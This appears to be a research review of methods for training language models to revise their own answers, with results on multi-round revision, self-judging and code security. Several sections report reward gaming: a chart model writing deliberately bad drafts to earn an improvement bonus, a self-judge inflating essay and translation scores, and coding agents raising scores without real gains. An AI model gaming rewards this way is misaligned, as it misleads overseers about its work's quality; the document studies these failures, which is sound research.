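In SCoRe, the model writes drafts and revisions, a checker scores them, and each update makes responses that scored well more likely. Because the model writes new drafts for every update, the distance in the one-round bound between the training drafts and the model's own is always zero, at least on the training problems. But Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained this way may still not learn to revise, because it can earn the same reward without changing its draft.

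### Why fresh drafts are not enough

In the first and simplest design, the model wrote a draft for a mathematics problem, read a fixed instruction to correct any error, and wrote a revision. Only a correct revision earned a reward. Drafts and revisions both improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

Under this reward, a model that writes an excellent draft and copies it does as well on the training problems as one that writes a weaker draft and corrects it. Kumar and colleagues argue that only correction carries over to new problems. This is a little too strong, since better drafts also help on new problems, although copying them leaves any remaining errors in place.

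Copying is also much easier to learn. Revision lowered the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 11.2 points. Copying every draft would have immediately eliminated that loss, while all the model's successful corrections together added only 4.6 points. Once a model copies nearly every draft, it rarely attempts a real revision that training could reward.

Behaviour collapse can also happen in supervised training. When Kumar and colleagues expanded their stored pairs to include some in which both answers were correct, the fine-tuned model scored 55.0% both before and after revision, and revision did not change whether any of its answers to the 500 test problems was correct.

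### SCoRe's two stages

Stage one of SCoRe makes better drafts useless as a source of reward. It maximises

E[ r(y₂) − β₂ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, y₂ is the revision, and π_ref is the original model. The KL penalty is strong and applies to the draft, so the drafts stay close to those of the original model. The model can then raise its reward only by revising them better.

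Stage two drops the strong penalty and rewards both the draft y₁ and the revision y₂, with an ordinary KL penalty on each. It also adds a bonus to the revision's reward:

bonus = α [ r(y₂) − r(y₁) ].

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, for example, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

| Draft | Revision | Reward for the draft | Reward for the revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
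| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

The reward is 3 higher for correcting a wrong draft than for leaving it wrong, and 3 lower for making a correct draft wrong than for keeping it correct. Without the bonus, both differences would be 1.

In the table, a wrong draft followed by a right revision earns more than two right answers, as it does for any α above 1. If training credits the draft with the total reward for both answers, a model that can reliably fix its mistakes earns the most by writing a wrong draft and then correcting it. This apparently did not happen with SCoRe on mathematics, since its drafts improved.

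In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also gave the model stored drafts from the original model to revise. They report that adding these to the model's own fresh drafts helped substantially, especially in stage two and when training data were limited, but they give no figures. It probably helped because an improving model makes fewer mistakes on its training problems, which leaves it fewer to practice correcting.

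### How much of SCoRe's gain comes from revision

In one test problem, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). The trained model's draft correctly reduced this to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gave the remainder of 192 as 1. Its revision replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying and got the right answer, 3.

Across the 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 60.0% for drafts to 64.4% for revisions. The table shows what happened when Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method.

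| Training | Draft | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single answers only, no revision | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Supervised self-training in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

In the last row, the model imitated its own successful revisions instead of learning from rewards. The full method did best, but the model solved only 15 fewer problems without stage one and only 9 fewer without the bonus, and differences this small could be chance. The evidence for each part comes as much from the training curves as from these scores. In those curves, stage one kept the model changing its answers.

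SCoRe corrected 29 problems and spoiled 7, which gives a recovery rate of 14.5% and a harm rate of 2.3%. At the untrained model's rates of 9.7% and 30.0%, revising SCoRe's drafts would have lowered accuracy by 14.1 points instead of raising it by 4.4. On mathematics, SCoRe mainly taught the model to keep right answers, which accounts for 16.6 points of this 18.5-point difference.

The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is also modest. The model trained only on single answers got 61.8% right without revision, 2.6 points below SCoRe's revised answers. However, SCoRe's revisions seem to help more than extra attempts. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over separate attempts added 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts and revising each once before the vote added 10.5.

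The programming results are better evidence of correction. On HumanEval, revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, although its drafts were no better than the untrained model's. Training nearly doubled the recovery rate to 32%, with 25 programs repaired, and lowered the harm rate to 6%.

Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision because of infrastructure limits, and they warn that later rounds may be less effective. SCoRe removes the mismatch between training drafts and the model's own drafts in the first round, but the mismatch can return in the second.

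### Keeping the draft out of the update

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates revision from drafting without keeping the drafts close to the original model's. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that reproduce a given chart. After each draft, the model receives either the image its program drew or an error message, so, unlike SCoRe's model, it has outside feedback.

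Fine-tuning on 160,000 charts and their programs made the model better at programming, but it then repeated its draft in more than 80% of revisions. Adding 7,000 examples of successful revisions by a larger model stopped the copying. The revisions were still worse than the drafts on average.

Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the current model writes one draft and eight revisions of it. Training compares the eight revisions and updates only the revision step. Because all eight start from the same draft, any difference in their scores comes from the revisions. In the second stage, training updates both steps. The table compares this method with simpler ones, using a score out of 100 for how well the charts match in text, colour, type and layout.

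| Training | Draft score | Revision score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Draft repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps, reward for the revision only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Bonus and a partial reward for the draft | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared draft only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
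| Shared draft, then both steps | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

The model in the second row learned to write very poor drafts, a third of which did not run, and then earned a bonus for fixing them. SCoRe's bonus could also have encouraged these deliberate mistakes. This model would be by far the best reviser in the table if judged by the gain from draft to revision.

Tang and colleagues explain the copying in the first row by saying that the model gets more reward for repeating its draft if changes make charts worse on average. The calculation for Gemini suggests the same explanation. Copying did little harm to the final result. The model in the third row copied more than half of its drafts and still finished only half a point behind the best method.

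In the full system, a model trained to answer once scored 84.3 on a chart test, and the model trained to revise scored 84.8 after one revision. Revision helped more clearly on Plot2Code, another chart test, where 97.7% of the revised programs ran, compared with 89.4% of the single-answer model's programs. On the first test, repeated revision raised the score to 86.5 at the fourth attempt, but a fifth attempt did not improve it.

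### Rewarding the critique

If only answers are rewarded, a model that finds its error but corrects it wrongly gets no credit for finding it. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model write a solution, a critique and a correction, and rewards each separately. A right solution gets 1, and a right correction gets 1 plus a bonus. A critique's score is the fraction of corrections sampled after it that are right, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The critique loses 1 if hand-written rules detect a hallucination in it.

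They also ran SCoRe on the same two open models, with a similar number of training tokens. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Model and method | Draft | Revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SCoRe | 52.3% | 53.6% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, with critique rewards | 53.2% | 57.4% | 15.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe | 72.1% | 74.8% | 28.3% | 7.2% |
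| Qwen2.5-7B, with critique rewards | 71.3% | 76.6% | 40.8% | 9.0% |

SCoRe thus also improves models other than Google's, but by less. The new method's gains are larger, though their exact size is uncertain because the paper's main results give different scores, 60.4% and 78.6%, for what seems to be the same test, since the baseline scores match exactly. The models also began with critiques written by a 72-billion-parameter model, so not all of their skill came from practice on their own drafts.

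When Bao and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained the model only on what follows them, test accuracy rose and then fell. With fresh solutions, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Fixed solutions give the model no direct practice in writing better ones, which could explain a lower peak but not a decline. The decline therefore supports the concern about outdated drafts.

In the other experiment, Bao and colleagues trained critics for three rounds and tested each critic on solutions from every round. Qwen's third critic scored 32.5% on second-round solutions but only 24.8% on solutions from its own round. It still did better on the third-round solutions than the first two critics, which scored 19.6% and 19.3%. Those solutions were evidently hard for every critic, and DeepSeek's results have the same pattern. Bao and colleagues attribute such drops to distribution shift, but the difficulty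 of the solutions may explain most of the drop.

### Using revision to teach better drafts

Kumar and colleagues treat it as a failure when all of the improvement ends up in the draft, but He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) aim for this result in *Self-Distillation Zero*. Their model revises during training so that it can answer well on the first attempt after training.

In the first phase, the model answers questions and a checker marks the answers. The model then rephrases right answers and starts over on wrong ones, and learns from about 6,000 revisions that turned out right. In the second phase, the model, now called the writer, writes one answer per question. A frozen copy from the first phase, called the reviser, reads the whole answer and its mark. At each position in the answer, the reviser computes probabilities for the next token, and the writer learns to match them. When the answer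 is wrong, most of the difference between the writer's and reviser's probabilities falls on a few tokens, so a single mark gives the writer feedback on specific parts of its answer.

Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics and programming tests was 49.8% before training, 57.6% after the first phase and 60.3% after the second. GRPO reached 53.1% with the same questions and a similar sampling budget. The second phase also made answers about half as long.

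The model kept its ability to revise. On AIME 2024 problems, revision added 1.1 points before training, 5.0 after the first phase and 5.3 after the second. But the prompt indicates whether the draft was right, much like the answer key in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The figures therefore measure how well the model tries again after its draft has been marked wrong, and they provide no evidence that it can judge its own work.

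Accuracy stopped improving after about 400 steps of the second phase. When He, Kaur and colleagues replaced the frozen reviser with the improved model, accuracy rose by at least another 3 points. The drafts had been fresh throughout, so in this case the outdated reviser had limited training.

### When practice on self-made errors does not help

The training signal matters as much as the source of the drafts. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, choose the better of two programs, and repair its own failed ones. All three tasks trained the same small set of added weights, so the model's writing and judging changed together. Unit tests provided the reward for writing, but the model learned repair by imitating a different program that had passed, or the dataset's solution if none had.

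Repair did not improve, as the untrained model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs and the final model fixed 3 of 36. The share of training programs that passed rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, but accuracy on HumanEval fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. At the fifth iteration, the KL divergence from the original model was 34 times as large as with reinforcement learning on writing alone.

The HumanEval drop is only three or four problems in a single run. The combined training also used more updates, which may explain part of the drift. Still, repair did not improve, which shows that fresh drafts are not enough if the target has little to do with the draft.

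A model that practices on its own errors can also become worse at fixing other people's. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had one model insert bugs into correct programs and then repair them, and rewarded it for bugs that were hard but not impossible to fix. They tested it on 127 programming tasks, each with bugs from people, from two language models, and from people editing a model's code. The model got better at repairing machine-made bugs. It also improved on human bugs at first, but then got worse as its own bugs became difficult in unrealistic ways.

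They fixed this by mixing in 900 bugs from the same kinds of sources as the tests, and by rewarding the model for inserting bugs that resembled those 900. The average repair rate was about 36%, 7.0 points higher than with plain self-play. The model inserted its bugs deliberately, so this doesn't quite test training on a model's natural mistakes. But like the stored drafts in SCoRe's second stage, it suggests that a mixture of sources can work better than the current model's errors alone.

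### Reasoning models trained only on final answers

Developers train many reasoning models with rewards for the final answer and no separate revision step. These models often reach an answer, check it and continue, which amounts to revising a draft within a single response. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, some trained by reinforcement learning and others by imitating reasoning models. In more than 90% of cases, rechecking left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, rechecking corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of cases.

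Rechecking still made the answers of all eight models 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate overall, an improvement on earlier models that lost accuracy when they revised. The share of corrections is low partly because accurate first answers leave few errors to fix. A model whose first answers are 80% right gains only 3 points by fixing 15% of its errors, although that recovery rate is about the same as SCoRe's. Rechecking uses many tokens, however, with 17% to 48% of the total coming after the first answer.

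Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning that they had cut off after anywhere from one to six answers. Training on text with six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points. As with behaviour collapse, almost all of the improvement came from better first answers, which added 3.75 points, while rechecking added only 0.3.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) reports a starker result for DeepSeek-R1. Checking its work after answering fixed only five failed answers, all through changes to formatting. Yet in the tests by Tsui and by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning models coped well with errors the experimenters had inserted. The models may be much better at catching errors they would not have made than at catching their own.

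A direct request to try again is a harder test, because the model learns that its answer was wrong. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers often ignored such requests. On about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Other models also gave less varied answers after this kind of training. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7%.

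Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that training makes a model more likely to give its most common answer, so even independent attempts will repeat it. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a 59% chance of giving it five times in a row without seeing its earlier attempts. Repetition alone therefore does not show that the earlier draft misled the model.

They then trained small models on whole conversations, telling them to "try again" after each wrong answer and penalizing repeated answers. This raised the rate of success within five attempts by up to 14%. But any right answer ended the conversation, so the models never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They could improve just by varying their guesses, whereas a reviser without an answer key also has to know when to stop.

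### Tasks without an answer checker

Nearly all of these rewards come from answer keys or tests. Summaries and advice have neither, and even charts are hard to score by rule. When Tang and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching chart elements, a chart with overlapping labels could receive full marks. Adding a language model as a second judge raised the separate score for visual quality from 78.6 to 83.7. He, Kaur and colleagues leave tasks without checkable answers as an open problem.

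A learned quality score could replace the answer key in SCoRe, but it would change which revisions earn a bonus. With an answer key, a correct draft and a correct revision get the same score, so changing a correct answer earns no bonus. A learned score would almost never be identical for two different texts, so any edit that scored slightly higher would earn a bonus, even if it made no real difference. A large α would magnify errors in the learned score. The model could also increase its bonus by writing drafts that score poorly, as the chart model did.

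Pásztor and colleagues' experiments are the closest existing test, since their reviser trained on its own drafts with a learned preference model as the judge. One of their models learned to write empty requests for information, which shows how a model can exploit such a judge, and the exploitation can build up over repeated revisions. Another model's revisions followed checkable instructions less often than its drafts did. Where such checks exist, including them in the reward would at least penalise revisions that stop following instructions.

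## What happens over many rounds of revision

A reviser stays aligned over many rounds if its later revisions still have the qualities people meant the preference labels or checks to capture, not just a high score on the metric it is optimising.

Detecting drift requires two measurements after every round. One is the score that the reviser is trying to raise, such as GPT-4's rating of a summary, and the other is an independent measure of the real aim, such as ratings from people who see only the finished summary. If the score rises while the independent measure stops improving or falls, the revisions have drifted. On math problems, matching the answer key is so close to the real aim that measuring accuracy is enough.

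### The two-rate model

Let a_t be accuracy after t rounds, h the harm rate and r the recovery rate. If both rates stay the same from round to round, then

a_{t+1} = a_t(1 − h) + (1 − a_t)r.

The first term counts the right answers that survive revision, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision repairs. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at

a* = r / (r + h).

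Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by 1 − r − h, so

a_t = a* − (1 − r − h)^t (a* − a_0).

The accuracy of the first drafts therefore affects how accuracy changes from round to round, but not the value it approaches. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derives these formulas, using two rates defined in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024).

The table applies them to Kumar and colleagues' one-round results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Only the first-draft and round 1 columns contain measurements.

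| Model | Recovery rate | Harm rate | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.7% | 30.0% | 52.6% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuned on stored pairs | 11.3% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 55.7% | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 75.7% | 86.1% |

After one round, SCoRe is 10 points ahead of the model fine-tuned on stored pairs. With unlimited rounds, it would be 24 points ahead, mostly because of its lower harm rate. But that rate is based on only seven correct answers that SCoRe changed to wrong ones. If there had been 14, its accuracy would level off at 76%.

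The bigger risk is that the rates change in later rounds, when SCoRe revises its own revisions, which it never trained on. If it then made 10% of correct answers wrong instead of 2.3%, its accuracy would approach 59%, slightly below that of its first drafts.

The rates can also change without any unfamiliar drafts, because some problems are harder than others. SCoRe repaired 29 of its 200 wrong answers, and the formula assumes that each had a 14.5% chance of repair. The first round would look the same if 58 of them had a 50% chance and the other 142 had none, but accuracy could then never exceed 71.6%, however many rounds the model ran.

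### Do the rates stay constant?

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* tests the model on eight language models and eight datasets. In each of five rounds, each language model saw the question and its own latest answer, then answered again. The researchers estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. For Llama-3-8B, they also measured the rates in each round and found them nearly constant.

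In another test, the experimenters chose Llama's starting answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. Accuracy converged to the same value every time, so the first draft made no difference to this model's final accuracy, even when the experimenters had supplied it.

However, half of the datasets consist of yes-no or multiple-choice questions, where a draft is one of a few labels, so round two can't contain a kind of draft that was missing from round one. These datasets therefore can't show whether the rates hold when drafts become unfamiliar. The models also weren't trained to revise, so there were no training drafts for their own drafts to differ from.

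The evidence for constant rates is weaker for longer texts. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) describes a system that revises replies in mental-health conversations on the advice of a second, auditing model. Before revision, 69.0% of conversations had reached a quality threshold. Over four rounds, that share rose to 77.3%, 83.9%, 86.7% and 87.8%. These figures are cumulative, so they can only rise. Of the conversations still below the threshold, the four rounds repaired 27%, 29%, 17% and 9%. The repair rate probably fell because the easier cases were fixed first.

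Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with up to five rounds of revision. Multiple-choice accuracy rose slowly, and few answers changed. Open-ended accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two, then often levelled off or fell, and more right answers turned wrong in later rounds.

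Part of that increase is expected, since a model with more right answers has more to spoil. But the falling curves are a problem for the two-rate model, which predicts that accuracy moves in only one direction as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. SRPO's rise and fall on chatbot answers also conflicts with this prediction. Unfamiliar drafts could be the cause, but so could having several kinds of wrong answer, as in the three-response example. Rahmani and colleagues' models also read all their earlier attempts, so the prompt changed from round to round.

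### A large first gain can hide damage

Zhang measured how one round of revision changed the accuracy of 29 open models on yes-no reading questions, school arithmetic and a test of causal reasoning. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. The size of a gain in one round is a poor guide to later rounds, as the results for two of the models that improved on arithmetic show.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
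|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| Right after revision | 43.0% | 86.1% |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) |
| Limit in the two-rate model | 64.6% | 92.0% |

Each model changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, but Llama had few right answers to begin with. If it kept changing 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones each round, it would lose a larger number as its accuracy rose, and its accuracy would level off at about 65%.

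The harm rate also depends on how the user asks for a revision. Zhang tried five revision instructions on 11 models, using the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Compared with the neutral wording, instructions that pushed harder for a change added more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

### When a model judges its own revisions

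Essays have no answer key, so a system that revises them needs some other guide. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both a judge, which scored an essay and suggested changes, and an author, which rewrote it. They started from 23 college application essays written by people and ran five rounds of revision, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Both roles had a scoring guide that covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

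They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same guide. Three of them scored each essay, and no one saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays about the same scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Grammar was the only category in which the human scores kept improving along with the judge's. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

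The inflation came from the shared conversation rather than from using a model as judge. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay alone, without the earlier versions, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Similarly, Khullar and colleagues found that models rated code more accurately in a fresh conversation.

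In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed six models through ten rounds of revising translations, sentences and mathematics solutions. They define self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true score. A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba per model, before revision and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0.

| Self-bias, in points | Before revision | After ten rounds |
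|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated a text about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. Two revisions did little more than change "added" to "clarified" and then to "elaborated", and the error remained. The human score stayed at −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

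Some of this growth would occur even if the model had no bias toward its own work. The procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the draft. If the scores contain random errors, this rule tends to keep revisions that the model overrated by chance, so its scores rise even when quality doesn't.

Revision worked better when the faults were easy to see. In another task, GPT-3.5 had to write a text that used about 30 given words. It used all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, after which it stopped improving.

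A more recent result suggests that self-bias matters less when a program can check the requirements. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models accepted or rejected corrections to their own drafts. They accepted program-verified corrections about as often as a model that hadn't written the draft did. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

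But a measured score can also be a poor measure of the real aim. In an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, which *SpecBench* (2026) reprints, coding agents repeatedly revised programs to raise such a score. In 73.8% of the attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips, the score rose without any gain in a more realistic test. On a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%.

### Security flaws in code revised ten times

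Code can become less safe while still passing its tests. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten programs they had checked for security flaws. GPT-4o revised each ten times under four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it. The researchers looked for flaws with automatic tools and by hand.

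The average program had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to improve a program that queried a database. By round two it had removed the protection against malicious input, and by round four it was building queries by joining pieces of text, a well-known security flaw.

When the instruction was to improve security, the runs still produced 38 different flaws, compared with 158 when the instruction was to add features. Only 27% of the security revisions made a program safer overall, and most of those came in the first three rounds. Some of the increase under the other instructions occurred because the programs grew, and more code leaves room for more flaws.

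*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 24 other programs. Each model revised every program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, which made 96 runs per model. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of runs ended with more flaws than they started with. For three other models, the paper counts only severe flaws, which increased in 10.5% of runs for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These lower rates don't show that the other models are safer, because the GPT-4o figure includes minor flaws.

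### Documents edited many times

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured only the harm that revision does in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They took real documents from 52 professions and gave 19 models pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage. Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and worked on its own output from the second edit on.

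The three best models, which newer ones have since replaced, lost an average of 25% of the content. The last column of the table shows what the result would have been if every round trip had lost the same share as the first.

| Content preserved | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Predicted from the first 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
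| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41.1% |

Extrapolating from one round is too pessimistic for all five models, by 7 to 25 points. It also gets the ranking wrong, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. These errors are a good reason not to rely on SCoRe's limit of 86%.

The damage slowed down but did not stop. GPT-5.4 fell below 60% after 100 edits, even though the same tasks kept recurring.

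About 80% of the loss came from occasional failures, each a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip, though the averages suggest a gradual decline. After 20 edits, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such failure. Someone who checked a few rounds could easily conclude that the system was safe.

The kind of document also mattered a great deal. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved nearly everything in Python code. Giving four models tools to edit files and run code left them about 6 points worse on average.

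### What this means for trained revisers

Nearly all of these models were prompted to revise and had never been trained on fixed drafts, so a mismatch between such drafts and their own can't explain their decline. Imperfect judges, vague instructions and ordinary mistakes are enough to make drafts worse over repeated revision.

A trained reviser could do better, because training can greatly reduce the harm rate, as it did for SCoRe. It could also do worse, because training against a judge like the one Pan and colleagues used would reward tricks that raise the judge's scores thousands of times. Their models found such tricks within a single conversation.

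Existing tests of trained revisers don't settle what happens over many rounds. SRPO's summaries kept or improved their win rate over most of five rounds, but GPT-4 was the only judge. RISE scored its five attempts against an answer key, but its main results come from a vote over all five answers. Pan and colleagues had people score each of many rounds of revision by prompted models, but nobody has done the same for a reviser trained on stored preference pairs.

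### Keeping the better draft

The simplest protection is to compare each revision with the draft and keep the better one. The two-rate model shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the revisions that repair an answer and a share f of those that spoil one. The recovery rate becomes rs and the harm rate hf, and in the limit

a* / (1 − a*) = (r / h) · (s / f).

For the untrained Gemini model, r/h is 0.32. A judge that accepts 90% of repairs and 20% of damaging revisions would raise the model's limit from 24% to 59%. A judge that accepts both equally often would only slow the decline. This could happen when a model judges its own revisions, since it may overlook the same errors when judging as when revising. Xu and colleagues' procedure included a judging step, but the translations still didn't improve.

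*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) got better results with the same idea on general questions. One model both revises and judges, and it stops when it no longer prefers the revision, after 3.4 rounds on average. GPT-4 compared the final answers with answers revised without a judge. There was no difference after one or two rounds, but with more rounds GPT-4 preferred the answers revised with a judge up to 72.5% of the time. Without a judge, the fifth revision beat the second only 33% of the time.

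The judge became less reliable as the answers improved. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons, it always preferred the first revision to the original answer, but its choice at the stopping point was nearly random. This matters little if the two answers are equally good, because a judge that accepts half of all pointless revisions will accept one more on average before it stops. A random choice is more serious if the revision contains a subtle error, which the 72.5% figure doesn't rule out because no people took part in the comparison.

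### Deciding when to revise and when to stop

A system can also decide before revising whether a second attempt is worthwhile. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide this from the first answer, using clues such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format.

| Model and task | Keep the draft | Always revise | Revise if the gate says so |
|---|---|---|---|
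| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. It helped Llama little, though even a perfect gate would have reached only 46.3%. For Qwen3-Coder, it eliminated the entire gain from revision.

Zhang also picked one of the three policies for each model and task, but the chosen policy still did worse than keeping the draft in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on new questions.

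A fixed limit on the number of rounds needs no classifier. In the two-rate model, the only reason to set one is to save computation, since revision either helps in every round or hurts in every round. If the rates change from round to round, a limit can also prevent damage. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code, but they did not test this rule. *PAIR-SAFE* recommends a single revision, claiming that this captures most of the benefit, but its pass rates show that one round brought 44% of the total gain and two rounds together brought 79%.

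### Outside checks

A check that doesn't depend on the reviser's own judgment avoids the shared blind spots. With a perfect answer key, f is zero and the limit is 100%, provided every wrong answer has some chance of being fixed. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* confirms that accuracy follows this prediction when the experimenters stop revising each answer once it is right.

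Most real checks are incomplete, so a reviser can do damage that the checks miss. Chen and colleagues tested several checks on code that GPT-5-Nano revised ten times. One was static analysis, in which a program scans code for known kinds of flaws. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 look for flaws that such a scan would miss.

| Check after each round | Runs with more severe flaws in the scan | Runs with more hidden flaws |
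|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Existing tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Static analysis | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and static analysis | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full set of checks | 0% | 2.1% |

Static analysis eliminated every increase in flaws that the scan could detect, but hidden flaws became more common. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted the function that checked users' input. The scan found nothing wrong because the remaining code matched no known flaw. The percentages fit 96 runs per row, which would mean that 20 runs ended with more hidden flaws with the scan, compared with 12 without it. A difference that small could be chance, but the scan did not protect against this kind of damage.

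The full set of checks also limits the size of each change and lists the parts of the program that security depends on. It rejects any revision that removes one of those parts without an equivalent replacement, and gives the model the reason. The full set cut the number of runs with more hidden flaws to about two, but left 23% of the requested changes undone.
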